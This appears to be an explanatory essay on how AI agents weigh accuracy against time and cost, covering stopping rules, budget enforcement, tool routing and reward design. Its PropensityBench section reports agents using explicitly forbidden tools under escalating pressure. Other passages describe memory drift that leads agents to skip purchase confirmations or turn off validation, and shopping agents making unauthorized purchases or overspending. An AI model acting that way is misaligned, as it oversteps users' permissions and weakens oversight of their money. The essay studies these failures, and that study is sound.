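Suppose a parent asks, "Quick, how much of this syrup can I give a two-year-old?" The parent asks for speed, but the apparent stakes make accuracy more important. For illustration, assume the agent chooses from the four-option menu, where an answer from memory takes five seconds and is right 70% of the time.

The agent should give weight to the parent's wording because the parent knows things the agent doesn't. The parent may be holding the bottle and asking only to double-check. A pharmacist might ask the same question and spot a wrong number at once. If agents ignore requests for speed whenever a topic sounds serious, users also can no longer plan around them and may start to exaggerate their urgency.

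However, the parent probably doesn't know that the fast answer is wrong three times in ten, and the child would bear the consequences. If a right answer is worth $500, choosing one search over the stronger model makes sense only if the parent's time is worth more than about $850 an hour, which few people mean when they type "quick". Time could be worth that much in an emergency, when delay does harm, but then emergency services or a poison center would usually be a better source than either option.

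The agent could also give the number with a warning that it came from memory and that checking it against the product label would take 30 seconds. This respects the request and gives the parent a choice. A parent who reads the warning may look at the bottle before pouring, which reduces the harm from a wrong number but doesn't make the number more accurate. The warning should come before the number because a parent in a hurry may skip it, particularly if the agent attaches one to every answer.

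Giving no number is a further option, and the stakes determine when it is best. If a right answer gains $G$ and a wrong one loses $L$, and the costs of producing the answer are small by comparison, answering is better than staying silent only when

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

If a wrong dose is ten times as bad as a right one is good, the answer has to be at least 91% reliable, and only the stronger model qualifies. At 50 times as bad, the threshold is 98% and none of the options qualifies. The agent should then direct the parent to the label or a pharmacist, which is also fast.

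For this parent, one search is a sensible minimum before giving any number, and a "quick" answer can still take 30 seconds. If the parent instead sets an exact limit, such as five seconds, the agent should meet it, but it can do so by saying that it has no reliable figure yet and is checking.

OpenAI's published guidance supports parts of this approach but doesn't specify how much checking an agent can skip to answer faster. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) gives incorrect medication dosages as an example of an execution error. It recommends measures including "controlling side effects" and "expressing uncertainty". It also wants the model to consider "which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and to ask questions as appropriate. This applies to the parent's question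 because the right response depends on whether the parent is double-checking a dose or about to pour it.

### What speed and thrift can't buy

A price on delay can reasonably decide how many sources an agent reads. It shouldn't decide whether the agent may use someone's credit card. The rule therefore needs a filter before the weighted sum:

$$\max_{a \in P(s)} \; V(s)\,p(a) - c(a) - w\,t(a)$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $P(s)$ is the set of actions the user has permitted in it, and $V(s)$ is the value of a right result given the stakes. Any caps on time and money still apply. Changing the price of a second, $w$, can affect which action in $P(s)$ the agent chooses, but it can't add an action to the set.

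Permission belongs in the filter because asking for speed doesn't grant it. Someone who wants a hotel quickly hasn't agreed to let the agent read their email to find their travel dates. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* includes a related expectation that agents with incomplete instructions will fill in details themselves "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

An agent should have specific permission before it takes an irreversible action, but the user can give that permission in advance. An absolute duty to confirm every such action is harder to defend, because some users want to buy non-refundable tickets without a second question, and constant questions defeat the purpose of an agent. "Buy non-refundable fares under $200 for this trip" is specific enough, but "Be fast" isn't, because it doesn't mention money that the user can't recover.

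Honestly reporting unchecked work is the strongest candidate for a rule without exceptions, because it costs the user almost nothing. The extra sentence takes about three seconds to read, which costs less than a cent if the user's time is worth $0.002 a second. Without it, the user can't tell a fast check from no check, and may rely on the result for something more serious than the original request. A user can ask for a short answer, but an agent shouldn't say or imply that it verified something when it didn't.

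What an agent remembers from ordinary conversations can weaken these limits. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, describes a preference for fast checkout that builds up over many conversations until the agent treats it as permission to skip confirming a purchase. This is an illustration, and the survey gives no data on how often it happens. The survey connects it to *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026), which studies how harmless conversations can gradually corrupt an agent's stored instructions and memories without any attacker.

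For example, a user might complain about a long checkout form, and the agent saves a note that the user likes fast checkout. A later summary shortens this to "skip unnecessary steps". On the next purchase, the agent counts the confirmation screen as one of those steps. Each change looks minor, but the last one affects what the agent may do with the user's money, and the user never agreed to it.

Where an agent stores such a note also matters. In its harm score, *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* gives long-term memory and core instruction files a weight of 3 and short-term note files a weight of 1.

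A developer can prevent this failure by storing preferences and permissions separately. The agent could then give more weight to avoiding delay because a user "likes fast checkout", but it could skip a confirmation only if a permission record allowed it. That record should contain the user's own words, the kind of purchase, the spending limit and an expiry date. Ding and colleagues describe an authorization design with a similar safeguard, in which a user's request can narrow an agent's access for a session but never widen it.

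Ding and colleagues point out that benchmarks for personalized agents reward following a stored preference but give no credit for correctly declining to apply it. Developers therefore have little reason to build agents that can decline. Of the 435 works the survey classified, 72 deal with what authorizes a stored item to influence an action, and 27 deal with reversing decisions that such an item caused.

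### Agents under pressure

An agent may know that an action is forbidden and still take it when a task becomes urgent. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) measured this with 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (an AI system copying itself or acquiring resources). In each scenario, the agent has a task and two simulated tools that could complete it. One tool is safe, and the instructions forbid the other and explain the harm it would do.

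The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that it didn't cause the error. If the agent doesn't use the forbidden tool, it receives up to 12 messages that apply increasing pressure of one of six kinds, including time and money. The time messages start with a deadline more than six months away and end with one less than an hour away, along with warnings of near-total losses. The senders also become more senior, from automated systems to executives.

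| Model | Used the forbidden tool, no pressure | After escalating pressure | Same pressure, harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

When the researchers asked whether the forbidden tool was allowed, the models answered "no" more than 99% of the time, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain the results. The last column suggests that some models were reacting to alarming tool names, since the warnings about the tool's effects stayed the same.

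Violations may also increase under pressure because the runs are longer. A run with all the messages can last 156 turns, compared with 12 at the first level, and a single use of the forbidden tool counts as a violation. In a longer run, the agent has more chances to use that tool and sees the safe tool fail more often. The messages clearly matter, because for some models more than 90% of the violations came immediately after a message. A control group with 12 neutral reminders would show how much of the increase came from the pressure.

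The figures combine all six kinds of pressure, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The design also gives the agent no safe way to finish the task. When a user asks for a quick answer, the agent can usually still finish safely by taking longer, so these percentages don't predict how often it would skip a check in that case.

Shimizu and colleagues' shopping experiment tested a milder kind of urgency, a low-stock notice. When product information was missing, the notice raised the models' purchase rate by 12 percentage points under the most permissive instruction, and by up to 40 points for individual models. People became more cautious in the same situation.

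Neither experiment measured how many safeguards an agent skips when told calmly that speed matters more than accuracy. The nearest evidence is the memory experiment described earlier, in which notes about a user who hates waiting led agents to turn off validation without any threat or deadline. But those notes weren't instructions for the task.

Calm instructions can also make models more likely to respect a limit. Shimizu and colleagues gave each model a short card listing when a particular person wanted to be asked first. The rate of unauthorized purchases fell for all 16 models, by 35 percentage points on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 42% to 11%, but Qwen3-Next-80B's was still 48%, down from 87%. The share of permitted purchases that the models failed to make also rose, from 15% to 36%. The researchers derived the cards from the test cases, so the models would probably do worse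 in new situations.

A developer has good reason to enforce the most important limits outside the agent, because a model can state a rule and then break it. Shimizu and colleagues tried this with a separate, cheaper model that reads the product information before each purchase and makes the agent ask the user if a concern is unresolved. When applied to the logged decisions, this check stopped every purchase made on missing or conflicting information. Using the shopping agent's own assessment of the evidence would have stopped only 60% of those purchases. The check led to 181 questions under the most permissive instruction, compared with 657 under a policy of always asking.

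The gaps in the product information were deliberate and easy to spot, so a real store would be a harder test. The check also ignores return terms, so final-sale items would need their own rule. Ordinary code could enforce it wherever an item is listed as non-returnable.

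## When another step is worth its cost, and how agents keep to a budget

The four-option example compared complete ways of finishing a task. A working agent faces a smaller decision after every result, which is whether to answer now or take another step. Suppose its answer would be right with probability $p_0$ if it stopped now, and with probability $p_1$ on average if it took one more step and then stopped. The step costs $c$ dollars and takes $t$ seconds. With $V$ as the value of a right answer and $w$ as the price of a second, the agent should take the step if

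$$V(p_1 - p_0) > c + wt$$

$p_1$ is hard to estimate because the agent has to predict how useful a result will be before seeing it. The decision analyst Ronald Howard gave the standard treatment of this problem in 1966, under the name "value of information". Information is valuable only if it could change the decision.

Suppose the agent thinks that answer X has a 70% chance of being right and answer Y has a 30% chance. A source that is right 80% of the time would raise the agent's accuracy to 80%, because the agent would switch to Y whenever the source supported it. If reading the source costs three cents and takes 20 seconds, and each second costs 0.2 cents, the total is seven cents, so reading it is worthwhile if a right answer is worth more than 70 cents. A source that is right only 65% of the time adds nothing by itself. Even if it supports Y, X is still more likely, at 56%, so the agent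 would give the same answer.

Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied the same idea to thinking and called it the "value of computation". More reasoning is worth the time it takes only if it might change what the agent does.

### Why looking one step ahead can stop too early

The 65% source becomes useful if the agent can read a second, independent source of the same quality. If both pick Y, the probability of Y rises to 60%, and the agent should switch from X to Y. The agent should read the second source only if the first picks Y. This plan raises accuracy by 4.1 percentage points, which is worth 82 cents if a right answer is worth $20. At seven cents a source, the plan costs about ten cents on average. An agent that looks only one step ahead would calculate that the first source is worthless and never read it.

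If its estimates are accurate, such an agent makes mistakes in one direction only. When a single step is worth its cost, taking it is right, because the agent can always stop afterwards. When no single step is worth its cost, a series of steps still might be. The full rule is therefore to continue if

$$\max_{n \ge 1}\,\big[V(p_n - p_0) - C_n\big] > 0$$

where $p_n$ is the expected accuracy of the best plan with up to $n$ more steps and $C_n$ is that plan's expected cost, including the price of delay.

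A tool call is often useful only as part of a longer plan. For example, finding the coordinates of one building doesn't give a cycling distance until the agent has the second building and the route. Agents also stop too early in practice, as in the simulated marketplace where they never looked beyond the third of 88 pages. Considering every possible plan would take too much computation, but an agent can compare a few, such as one more search with three more.

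### Calibrate-Then-Act: giving the agent its own odds

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tests whether a language model can apply a stopping rule when given the numbers the rule needs. Each extra step multiplies the reward for a right answer by a discount factor, instead of subtracting a fixed amount. With a factor of 0.8, a right answer earns 1 point immediately, 0.8 after one extra step and 0.64 after two. A wrong answer earns nothing. Because each step removes a share of the reward, making right answers worth more points doesn't change when the agent should stop.

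The simplest of the three settings is a game with three boxes, one of which contains a prize. The agent can check a box, which reduces the prize's value, or commit to one. The small model Qwen3-8B followed the reference policy in 94% of 100 games when it knew each box's probability and could reason before acting. This fell to 20% when it knew the probabilities but couldn't reason first, and to 23% when it could reason but didn't know the probabilities. The 23% result is weak evidence about the model's reasoning, because without the probabilities the model couldn't know which box to check first.

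Ding and colleagues describe the optimal policy as committing when the likeliest box's probability exceeds the discount, and checking that box otherwise. This rule is slightly too simple. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a discount of 0.6, an agent following it would check, but committing immediately earns 0.50 on average and checking first earns at most 0.48. Average reward is therefore a safer way to compare agents than how often they follow the rule. The reasoning agent that was given the probabilities earned 0.625 on average, compared with 0.476 for the one that wasn't.

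In the second setting, the model answers 1,000 factual questions and may search once before each answer. It should search if

$$\gamma\, p_{\text{search}} \ge p_{\text{memory}}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount, $p_{\text{search}}$ is its chance of being right after a search and $p_{\text{memory}}$ is its chance without one. Its accuracy after a search was 57.8%, so with a discount of 0.5 it should answer from memory whenever it is more than 29% sure.

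All the agents received the discount and the average accuracy after a search. Calibrate-Then-Act (CTA) added an estimate of $p_{\text{memory}}$ for each question. A curve fitted to earlier questions converted the model's stated confidence into a realistic probability, which cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 62 percentage points to three.

| Method | Searched | Accuracy | Average reward |
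|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always search | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Prompted, no reasoning | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Prompted, with reasoning | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| CTA, with reasoning | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

CTA searched more when the penalty for searching was smaller, while the prompted agents adapted weakly or not at all. However, CTA's reward was only 0.010 higher than the reasoning agent's, and the penalties were unusually large. Each search multiplied the answer's value by a discount between 0.1 and 0.65, so it removed at least 35% of that value. A one-cent search would remove only 1% of the value of a one-dollar answer.

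In the third setting, a coding task, the agent has to read a data file without knowing which character separates the columns, which quote character the file uses or how many header rows to skip. It can run a small test that reveals one of these facts, or guess all three and run its code. File names give hints, and a tiny separate model learned to estimate the probability of each option from them. It was right 67% of the time, which is about the best possible because the experimenters chose the formats partly at random.

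Here the researchers also used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding runs that score well. The prompted agent averaged 0.229 without the probabilities and 0.240 with them, and the trained agent averaged 0.259 without them and 0.268 with them. The agent trained without the probabilities always tested before running any code, whatever the costs, although its training data contained the same link between file names and formats.

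Across 300 test tasks, the advantage of training with probabilities was statistically significant when running code cost little compared with testing, and disappeared when it cost a lot. A programmer who knew the costs could have done about as well as the trained CTA agent by switching between two fixed policies. Guessing the format from the file name and running the code did about as well as the agent at three of the four cost levels, and always testing first did as well at the fourth, where running code cost the most.

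The probabilities also have to be accurate. When the researchers degraded them until they were right only 52% of the time, the CTA agent's reward fell to 0.251, lower than the agent trained without them. When the probabilities were confidently wrong, it fell to 0.203. An agent without reliable estimates of its own accuracy may do better with a fixed rule.

### A ranking of tools doesn't say how many to take

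A similar decision arises before the agent starts work. A developer may have dozens of tools available, and each one the agent can see adds text to its context and may add fees or expose private data. A router can rank the tools by relevance, but someone still has to decide how far down the list to go. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, score a set of tools $A$ as

$$U(A) = \mathbf{1}\{\text{A contains every tool the task needs}\} - \lambda \sum_{j \in A} c_j$$

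where the first term is 1 or 0, $c_j$ is the cost of tool $j$ and $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost. Looking one tool ahead, the developer should add the next tool if the increase in the chance of having a complete set, divided by the tool's cost, is at least $\lambda$. This is the stopping rule again, and it can stop too early in the same way. If a refund needs both a customer lookup and an order lookup, neither adds anything alone, so the developer has to compare stopping now with every longer list.

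Relevance scores also don't account for cost. Suppose tool A adds 0.6 to the value of the result and costs four units, while tool B adds 0.4 and costs one. Per unit of cost, A adds 0.15 and B adds 0.40, so if $\lambda$ is 0.2, the developer should include B and leave out A. A cutoff on relevance alone can't produce this result, because any cutoff low enough to admit B also admits A.

Feng and colleagues trained a small classifier, CAM-DF, to choose the cutoff in a ranked list of tools. It moves down the list and decides at each point whether to stop, using the scores and costs of the tools already chosen and those remaining. Training weights each mistake by the payoff it loses.

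On 67 retail customer-service tasks with equal tool costs, CAM-DF averaged 0.400, compared with 0.376 for a tuned cutoff on relevance and 0.277 for giving every task the same number of tools. Perfect cutoffs would have scored 0.513. CAM-DF's advantage over the tuned cutoff wasn't statistically significant at this cost level but became clearer at a higher one. On 114 telecom tasks with unequal costs, CAM-DF averaged −0.001, no better than providing no tools. A simple cutoff is therefore a reasonable start when tools cost about the same, and a learned one is more useful when costs are high and unequal.

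In live retail runs, agents saw 4.4 of the seven lookup tools on average and completed 67% of tasks, compared with 58% when they saw all seven. That difference could be due to chance. Leaving out one necessary tool reduced success from 67% to 24%. CAM-DF chooses which tools to show before any of them runs, so it can't add a tool if an early result shows that the agent needs one. Letting the agent request a missing tool would reduce that risk.

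### Showing the agent its remaining budget

When the whole task has a spending cap, a step can pass the stopping rule and still be a mistake. Suppose 40 cents remain and a right answer is worth $10. A 30-cent report would add five percentage points of accuracy, worth 50 cents, so it passes. A 20-cent check would add ten points, worth $1. The agent can't afford both, so it should skip the report and save the money for the check.

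To plan like this, the agent has to know how much of its budget remains. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) presents Budget Tracker, which adds a short notice after each tool result showing how many calls to each tool the agent has used and how many remain. At the start, it also advises the agent on how to use tools at different budget levels. The model needs no extra training.

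The researchers tested it on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent web browsing. With up to 100 searches and 100 page visits allowed per question, the notice raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6%. Without the notice, the agent used only about 14 searches and usually stopped because it concluded that it had an answer or was stuck. With limits of ten searches and ten visits, the notice raised accuracy from 10.3% to 12.8% and cost from 5.2 to 6.8 cents per question. Each extra right answer therefore cost about 64 cents, so the notice is worth using only if a right answer is worth more than that to the user, even before counting any delay.

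The notice also tells the agent to make the best use of the available resources, so it tends to increase spending at the same limit. That suits users who want the agent to use the full allowance, but it suits thrifty users less well, because "at most 100 searches" isn't a request for more searching.

The effect was much larger on 500 software-repair tasks, where the limit ended many runs. With 50 tool calls per task, the notice raised Gemini 3 Flash's success rate from 36.8% to 55.4% and barely changed the cost. Without the notice, the success rate was only 53.2% even with 60 calls. This is probably because an agent that is shown the limit submits its repair before the calls run out.

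The same researchers built a larger system, BATS, which uses the remaining budget to plan and check the work. It runs as follows:

1. The agent sorts the clues in a question into those that can generate candidate answers and those that are better for checking a candidate.
2. It writes a branching checklist and updates it after each result. Failed steps stay on the list so that the agent doesn't repeat them.
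3. When the agent proposes an answer, a checking prompt marks each clue as satisfied, contradicted or impossible to verify.
4. Depending on those marks and the remaining budget, the agent accepts the answer, continues in the same direction or tries another one. If it continues or changes direction, a summary replaces the earlier work, which saves tokens.
5. When any tool's budget runs out, a model picks the best of the verified answers.

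BATS raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on BrowseComp to 24.6%, about twice that of the ordinary agent with the same limits. A version that stopped at its first verified answer reached 18.7%, so almost half of the gain came from starting new attempts until the budget was gone. Using the whole budget follows the caps rule described earlier, which gives no credit for saving money. A user who puts a price on time or money would often prefer the version that stops early. On 289 Chinese browsing questions, that version reached just over 37% accuracy for about 23 cents a question, while repeated runs with a majority vote cost more than twice as much for a comparable result.

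### Planning under a hard cap

In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied a stricter problem in which each tool call has its own price and a run that exceeds the budget scores zero. They added prices to 765 tasks from an existing tool-use benchmark. Each task had a budget of 50 units and about 20 tools, priced at random between 5 and 50 units a call, so one bad choice could use up the whole budget.

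Their system, INTENT, examines a tool call before the agent makes it. A separate model imitates the tools' outputs, so the agent can rehearse the rest of the task without paying. In the rehearsal every call succeeds, which reveals the agent's current plan. INTENT then allows for failures by dividing each price by the predicted chance that the call will give the agent what it wants:

$$\gamma \sum_k \frac{c_k}{\rho_k} \le B$$

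Here $c_k$ is the price of call $k$, $\rho_k$ is its predicted chance of success, $B$ is the remaining budget, and $\gamma$ (unrelated to the discount above) sets how cautious the system is. The division is the earlier retry formula when successful and failed calls cost the same.

Suppose 50 units remain and the agent plans a 10-unit call that works half the time and a 28-unit call that works 80% of the time. The listed prices add up to 38, but the expected cost including retries is 10/0.5 + 28/0.8 = 55. With $\gamma = 1$, INTENT blocks the first call and shows the agent the whole plan with its predicted success rates, so it can look for a cheaper route. If the plan fits the budget, INTENT allows the call and skips the rehearsal at later steps as long as the agent follows the approved plan.

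A simpler version, called MCO, simulates the task once with random outcomes and adds up the prices. A lucky simulation can make an expensive plan look affordable, so INTENT uses success rates instead.

### Telling an agent its budget or enforcing it

The same experiment compared agents that were kept within the budget by an outside program with agents that only knew the prices and how much they had spent. GPT-4.1 mini answers without a separate reasoning stage, while GPT-5 nano reasons first. A task counted as solved only if the agent stayed within budget.

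| Method | GPT-4.1 mini: within budget | Solved | GPT-5 nano: within budget | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cost information | 34.5% | 19.1% | 24.7% | 18.1% |
| Told prices and spending | 67.2% | 30.9% | 87.6% | 48.5% |
| Enforced, fixed quota per tool | 100% | 46.4% | 100% | 57.7% |
| Enforced, BATS | 100% | 53.0% | 100% | 52.8% |
| Enforced, MCO | 100% | 58.9% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Enforced, INTENT | 100% | 63.8% | 100% | 76.0% |

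Telling the agents their budget helped a lot, but GPT-4.1 mini still overspent on about one task in three and GPT-5 nano on one in eight. Both are small models, and larger ones may comply more often. Even so, enforcing a prepaid balance or a legal spending limit requires a program that refuses any call that would exceed it.

Blocking overspending explains only part of INTENT's advantage. When GPT-5 nano was only told the limit, it broke the budget in 12.4% of tasks. If enforcement had made all of those tasks succeed, the success rate would have been 60.9%. INTENT reached 76.0%, so at least 15 percentage points must come from better planning. An agent therefore needs to be given its budget even when a program enforces it, because a refusal at the last moment comes too late to change the plan.

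The budget in this experiment covers tool fees but not tokens, and INTENT used 1.7 times as many tokens as the agent without cost information with GPT-4.1 mini, and 2.4 times as many with GPT-5 nano. The extra tokens are worth paying for when one call to a financial database costs several dollars, but with one-cent searches, the planning could easily cost more than it saves. Training INTENT's outcome-prediction model also requires records of earlier tool calls, although a few thousand were enough for strong results.

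A budget is harder to enforce when a call has no fixed price. The cost of asking another model depends on how much that model writes, so the program has to set aside the highest possible charge before allowing the call. It should also reserve enough for the final answer, or the agent may spend the whole budget on research and be unable to report what it found.

### Can agents predict what they will spend?

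All of this planning depends on knowing how much the rest of the task will cost. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can estimate this by having them replay their own work. The researchers first recorded a complete run without enforcing a budget. They then showed the same model the run up to the end of each turn, along with the amount spent so far, and asked it to estimate a range for the remaining cost. The model could also say that it couldn't finish within the budget. Because the model made these forecasts during a replay, they didn't add to the measured cost of the task.

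They used five models in four environments:

- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to target squares, with a limit of 2,500 tokens.
- Search-R1, questions that require several searches, with a limit of 3,500 tokens.
- SWE-bench, software repairs, with a limit of 160 turns.
- Warehouse, a simulation of 24 weeks of stock purchases, with limits on money, time and storage space.

On runs that succeed, a forecast earns points only if its range contains the true amount, and narrower ranges earn more. If the agent needs another 1,000 tokens, a range of 900 to 1,100 scores 0.8. A range of 500 to 1,500 scores zero because it is as wide as the true amount.

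The forecasts were poor. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result, on Warehouse, where 50.2% of its ranges contained the true amount. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figure was 30.3% on SWE-bench and 23.1% on Search-R1. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, forecasts were more often too low than too high. Lin and colleagues also found that weaker models tended to be more optimistic than stronger ones in the same environment.

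Success at a task was a weak guide to how well a model forecast its cost, so a developer can't choose a good forecaster by looking at task scores. On Search-R1, Opus solved the most questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave better ranges. The paper reports a correlation of about 0.35 between task success and estimation, though it describes this as the correlation with the accuracy of the ranges in one place and with predictions of success or failure in another. The correlation calculated from the published results is about 0.45 for either measure, across the 15 combinations left after excluding Warehouse, which has no separate success rate.

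Simple arithmetic sometimes predicts resource use as well as the model does. On Warehouse, the researchers compared the models' predictions with a forecast that assumes the average use per turn so far will continue. The models were usually better at predicting storage space, especially early on, but often no better at predicting money.

Training improved the success predictions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, more than it improved its ranges. After learning from examples, the model predicted success or failure in Sokoban with about 90% accuracy, up from 25.5%. Its ranges contained the true amount 47% of the time after training on examples followed by reinforcement learning, up from 10.5%. Reinforcement learning without the examples failed, and the model either called every task impossible or wrote answers in an invalid format. Forecasters trained on one task kept only 17% to 36% of their score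 on another, so a developer would probably need logs from each kind of work.

### Stopping when the agent predicts failure

An agent can save money by acting on a forecast of failure. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if each recorded run had ended the first time the model classified the task as impossible.

| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped early | Wrong "impossible" forecasts on successful runs |
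|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 124 of 215 | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 123 of 221 | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 101 of 183 | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.8% | 140 of 306 | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 62 of 169 | 2.2% |

The overall success rate fell by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Whether the savings justify that drop depends on how much a success is worth. Suppose 40 out of 100 tasks fail, each failed run costs 50 cents, and stopping early saves half of that cost. The total saving is $10. If stopping early also ends three runs that would have succeeded, it is worthwhile only when a success is worth less than about $3.33. A user who values a right answer at $20 would lose $60 to save $10. For that user, an agent that predicts failure should ask before quitting.

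The warnings also tend to come late. In runs that eventually failed, models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. On Search-R1, early stopping saved almost nothing because the runs were short. The estimated savings also leave out the cost of asking for a forecast after every turn, so a deployed agent would save less unless it asked only occasionally.

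### When the budget will not be enough

An agent in this position can warn the user, return what it has, or ask for more money or time. Warning early keeps the other two possible. Models warn late, so a developer shouldn't wait for them and can have a program check the spending at fixed points. If an agent has spent 25 cents on five of 12 planned steps, it will spend 60 cents in total at the same rate. With a 40-cent cap, it should warn the user while 15 cents remain. If the logs show that tasks usually cost 40% more than the agent forecasts, the program can raise the agent's forecasts by 40%.

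Partial work is worth returning if the user can use it. Someone who asked for ten suppliers can start calling the seven the agent found, as long as the agent says that three are missing. A half-finished database change may be worse than no change, so an agent that can't finish should restore the original, and it should keep enough of its budget in reserve to do so. Before starting such a change, the agent should compare its forecast with the budget.

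Asking for a larger budget makes sense when the extra spending passes the stopping rule. Suppose the agent has used up its budget, its current answer has a 60% chance of being right, and another 30 cents would raise that to 85%. Leaving delay aside, the user should agree if a right answer is worth more than $1.20, which is 30 cents divided by 0.25. The request should state the extra amount and the expected improvement, so that the user can decide without reading through the work. If the user is away, the agent can deliver the partial result with the request attached.

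An agent that regularly underestimates costs may ask for another ten cents, spend it and ask again. Each request can look reasonable even though the user would have refused the total at the start. A second request should therefore include the first forecast, the actual cost and a new estimate that allows for the error. After two forecasts that were much too low, the user has good reason to take the partial result and stop.

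## Training a model to follow stated priorities

A program can refuse any call that would exceed a cap, but it can't make an agent weigh accuracy against cost sensibly within the cap. A developer can prompt or train the model to do this.

### Why a prompt may not be enough

ToolOrchestra is a training method from NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong. Before training a model, Su and colleagues tested prompting. They gave 300 problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of PhD-level questions, to GPT-5 and Qwen3-8B, along with four models that each could call for help. They told both to get the best results at the lowest cost. The table shows where the calls went, and its last column is for Orchestrator-8B, the model they later trained from Qwen3-8B.

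| Model called | GPT-5, prompted | Qwen3-8B, prompted | Orchestrator-8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32% | 73% | 33% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66% | 5% | 33% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 16% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 2% | 5% | 6% |

GPT-5 sent 98% of its calls to itself or a smaller GPT-5 model, and Qwen3-8B sent 73% of its calls to GPT-5. These shares don't prove that either model ignored the instruction to get the "best results at the lowest cost". The instruction doesn't specify how much quality to give up for a lower cost, so sending two-thirds of the calls to a cheap model is a reasonable way to follow it.

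The main experiment provides stronger evidence. GPT-5 scored 21.2% on the exam when it could call other models, at an average cost of 17.8 cents a question. Orchestrator-8B had the same tools and scored 37.1% at 9.2 cents a question. Because Orchestrator-8B was both more accurate and cheaper, no weighting of accuracy against cost can justify GPT-5's choices. Those choices also changed with the list of tools. When the list included Claude Opus 4.1, the strongest model available, GPT-5 sent it 65.6% of its calls.

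An even split of calls between models isn't a sign of success either. In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026), an untrained 4-billion-parameter model sent most of its calls to one of three models, and training brought the shares to 34.2%, 33.1% and 32.6%. There is no reason to expect equal shares to be best unless the three models are equally good and equally priced for every task. *E³-Orch* (2026) has more convincing results. During training, the cheaper model's share of calls rose from 59% to 75% on mathematics problems but fell from 55% to 32% on ALFWorld, a simulated household.

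The pilot tested one plain instruction, so it doesn't rule out better prompts. *AOrchestra* (2026) describes how one model can analyze an agent's past runs and edit the agent's instructions over several rounds to improve the balance of performance and cost. The agent's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same. A developer should probably try this before training, since a prompt is much easier to change back.

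### How ToolOrchestra turns a priority into a reward

ToolOrchestra uses reinforcement learning, so the central question is how to score each attempt. The training works like this:

1. A language model writes an instruction in words, such as a request to save money, and a matching list of numbers between 0 and 1 called the preference vector. The vector has one number for each tool and one each for a correct outcome, cost and delay. Another model checks that the words and numbers agree.
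2. The training program adds the words to a task, and Qwen3-8B attempts it eight times. The model sees the words but not the numbers.
3. For each attempt, the program counts the calls to each tool and records the dollars spent, the time taken and whether GPT-5 judged the answer correct. Cost and time enter as negative numbers, so higher is always better.
4. The program rescales each measurement from 0 for the lowest in the batch to 1 for the highest. It ignores any measurement that is the same for all attempts.
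5. It multiplies each rescaled measurement by the matching preference number and adds the results. This sum is the dot product of the two lists.
6. Training makes attempts that score above the batch average more likely in future, and the others less likely.

The reward for an attempt $\tau$ is therefore

$$R(\tau) = \begin{cases} M_\tau \cdot P & \text{if the attempt solved the task} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

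where $M_\tau$ is the list of rescaled measurements and $P$ is the preference vector. The zero for failed attempts prevents an easy way to cheat. Without it, an agent told to save money could earn a high reward by guessing immediately.

About 4,000 of the tasks are synthetic. They come from ten fields and include booking a restaurant table and changing a railway ticket. Each gives the agent a random subset of the tools, and prices vary between tasks, so the agent can't succeed by memorizing that one model is good value.

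The rescaling has the weakness described earlier for 0-to-1 scores, so the same preference number can represent very different amounts of money in different batches.

### A user with confidential files

Su and colleagues print only one instruction with its vector. In it, a company employee has confidential information on a server with enough hardware to run open models, and wants to avoid calls to outside services as much as possible. The available tools are web search, local search, two open models (Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.3-70B) and two OpenAI models (o3-mini and o3). The vector has a 1 for local search and each open model, and a 0 for everything else, including accuracy, cost and delay.

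Suppose five attempts at one task go as follows. The figures are hypothetical.

| Attempt | Local searches | Qwen calls | Llama calls | o3 calls | Solved | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0.83 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Yes | 3.00 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Yes | 3.00 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes | 0 |
| E | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No | 0 |

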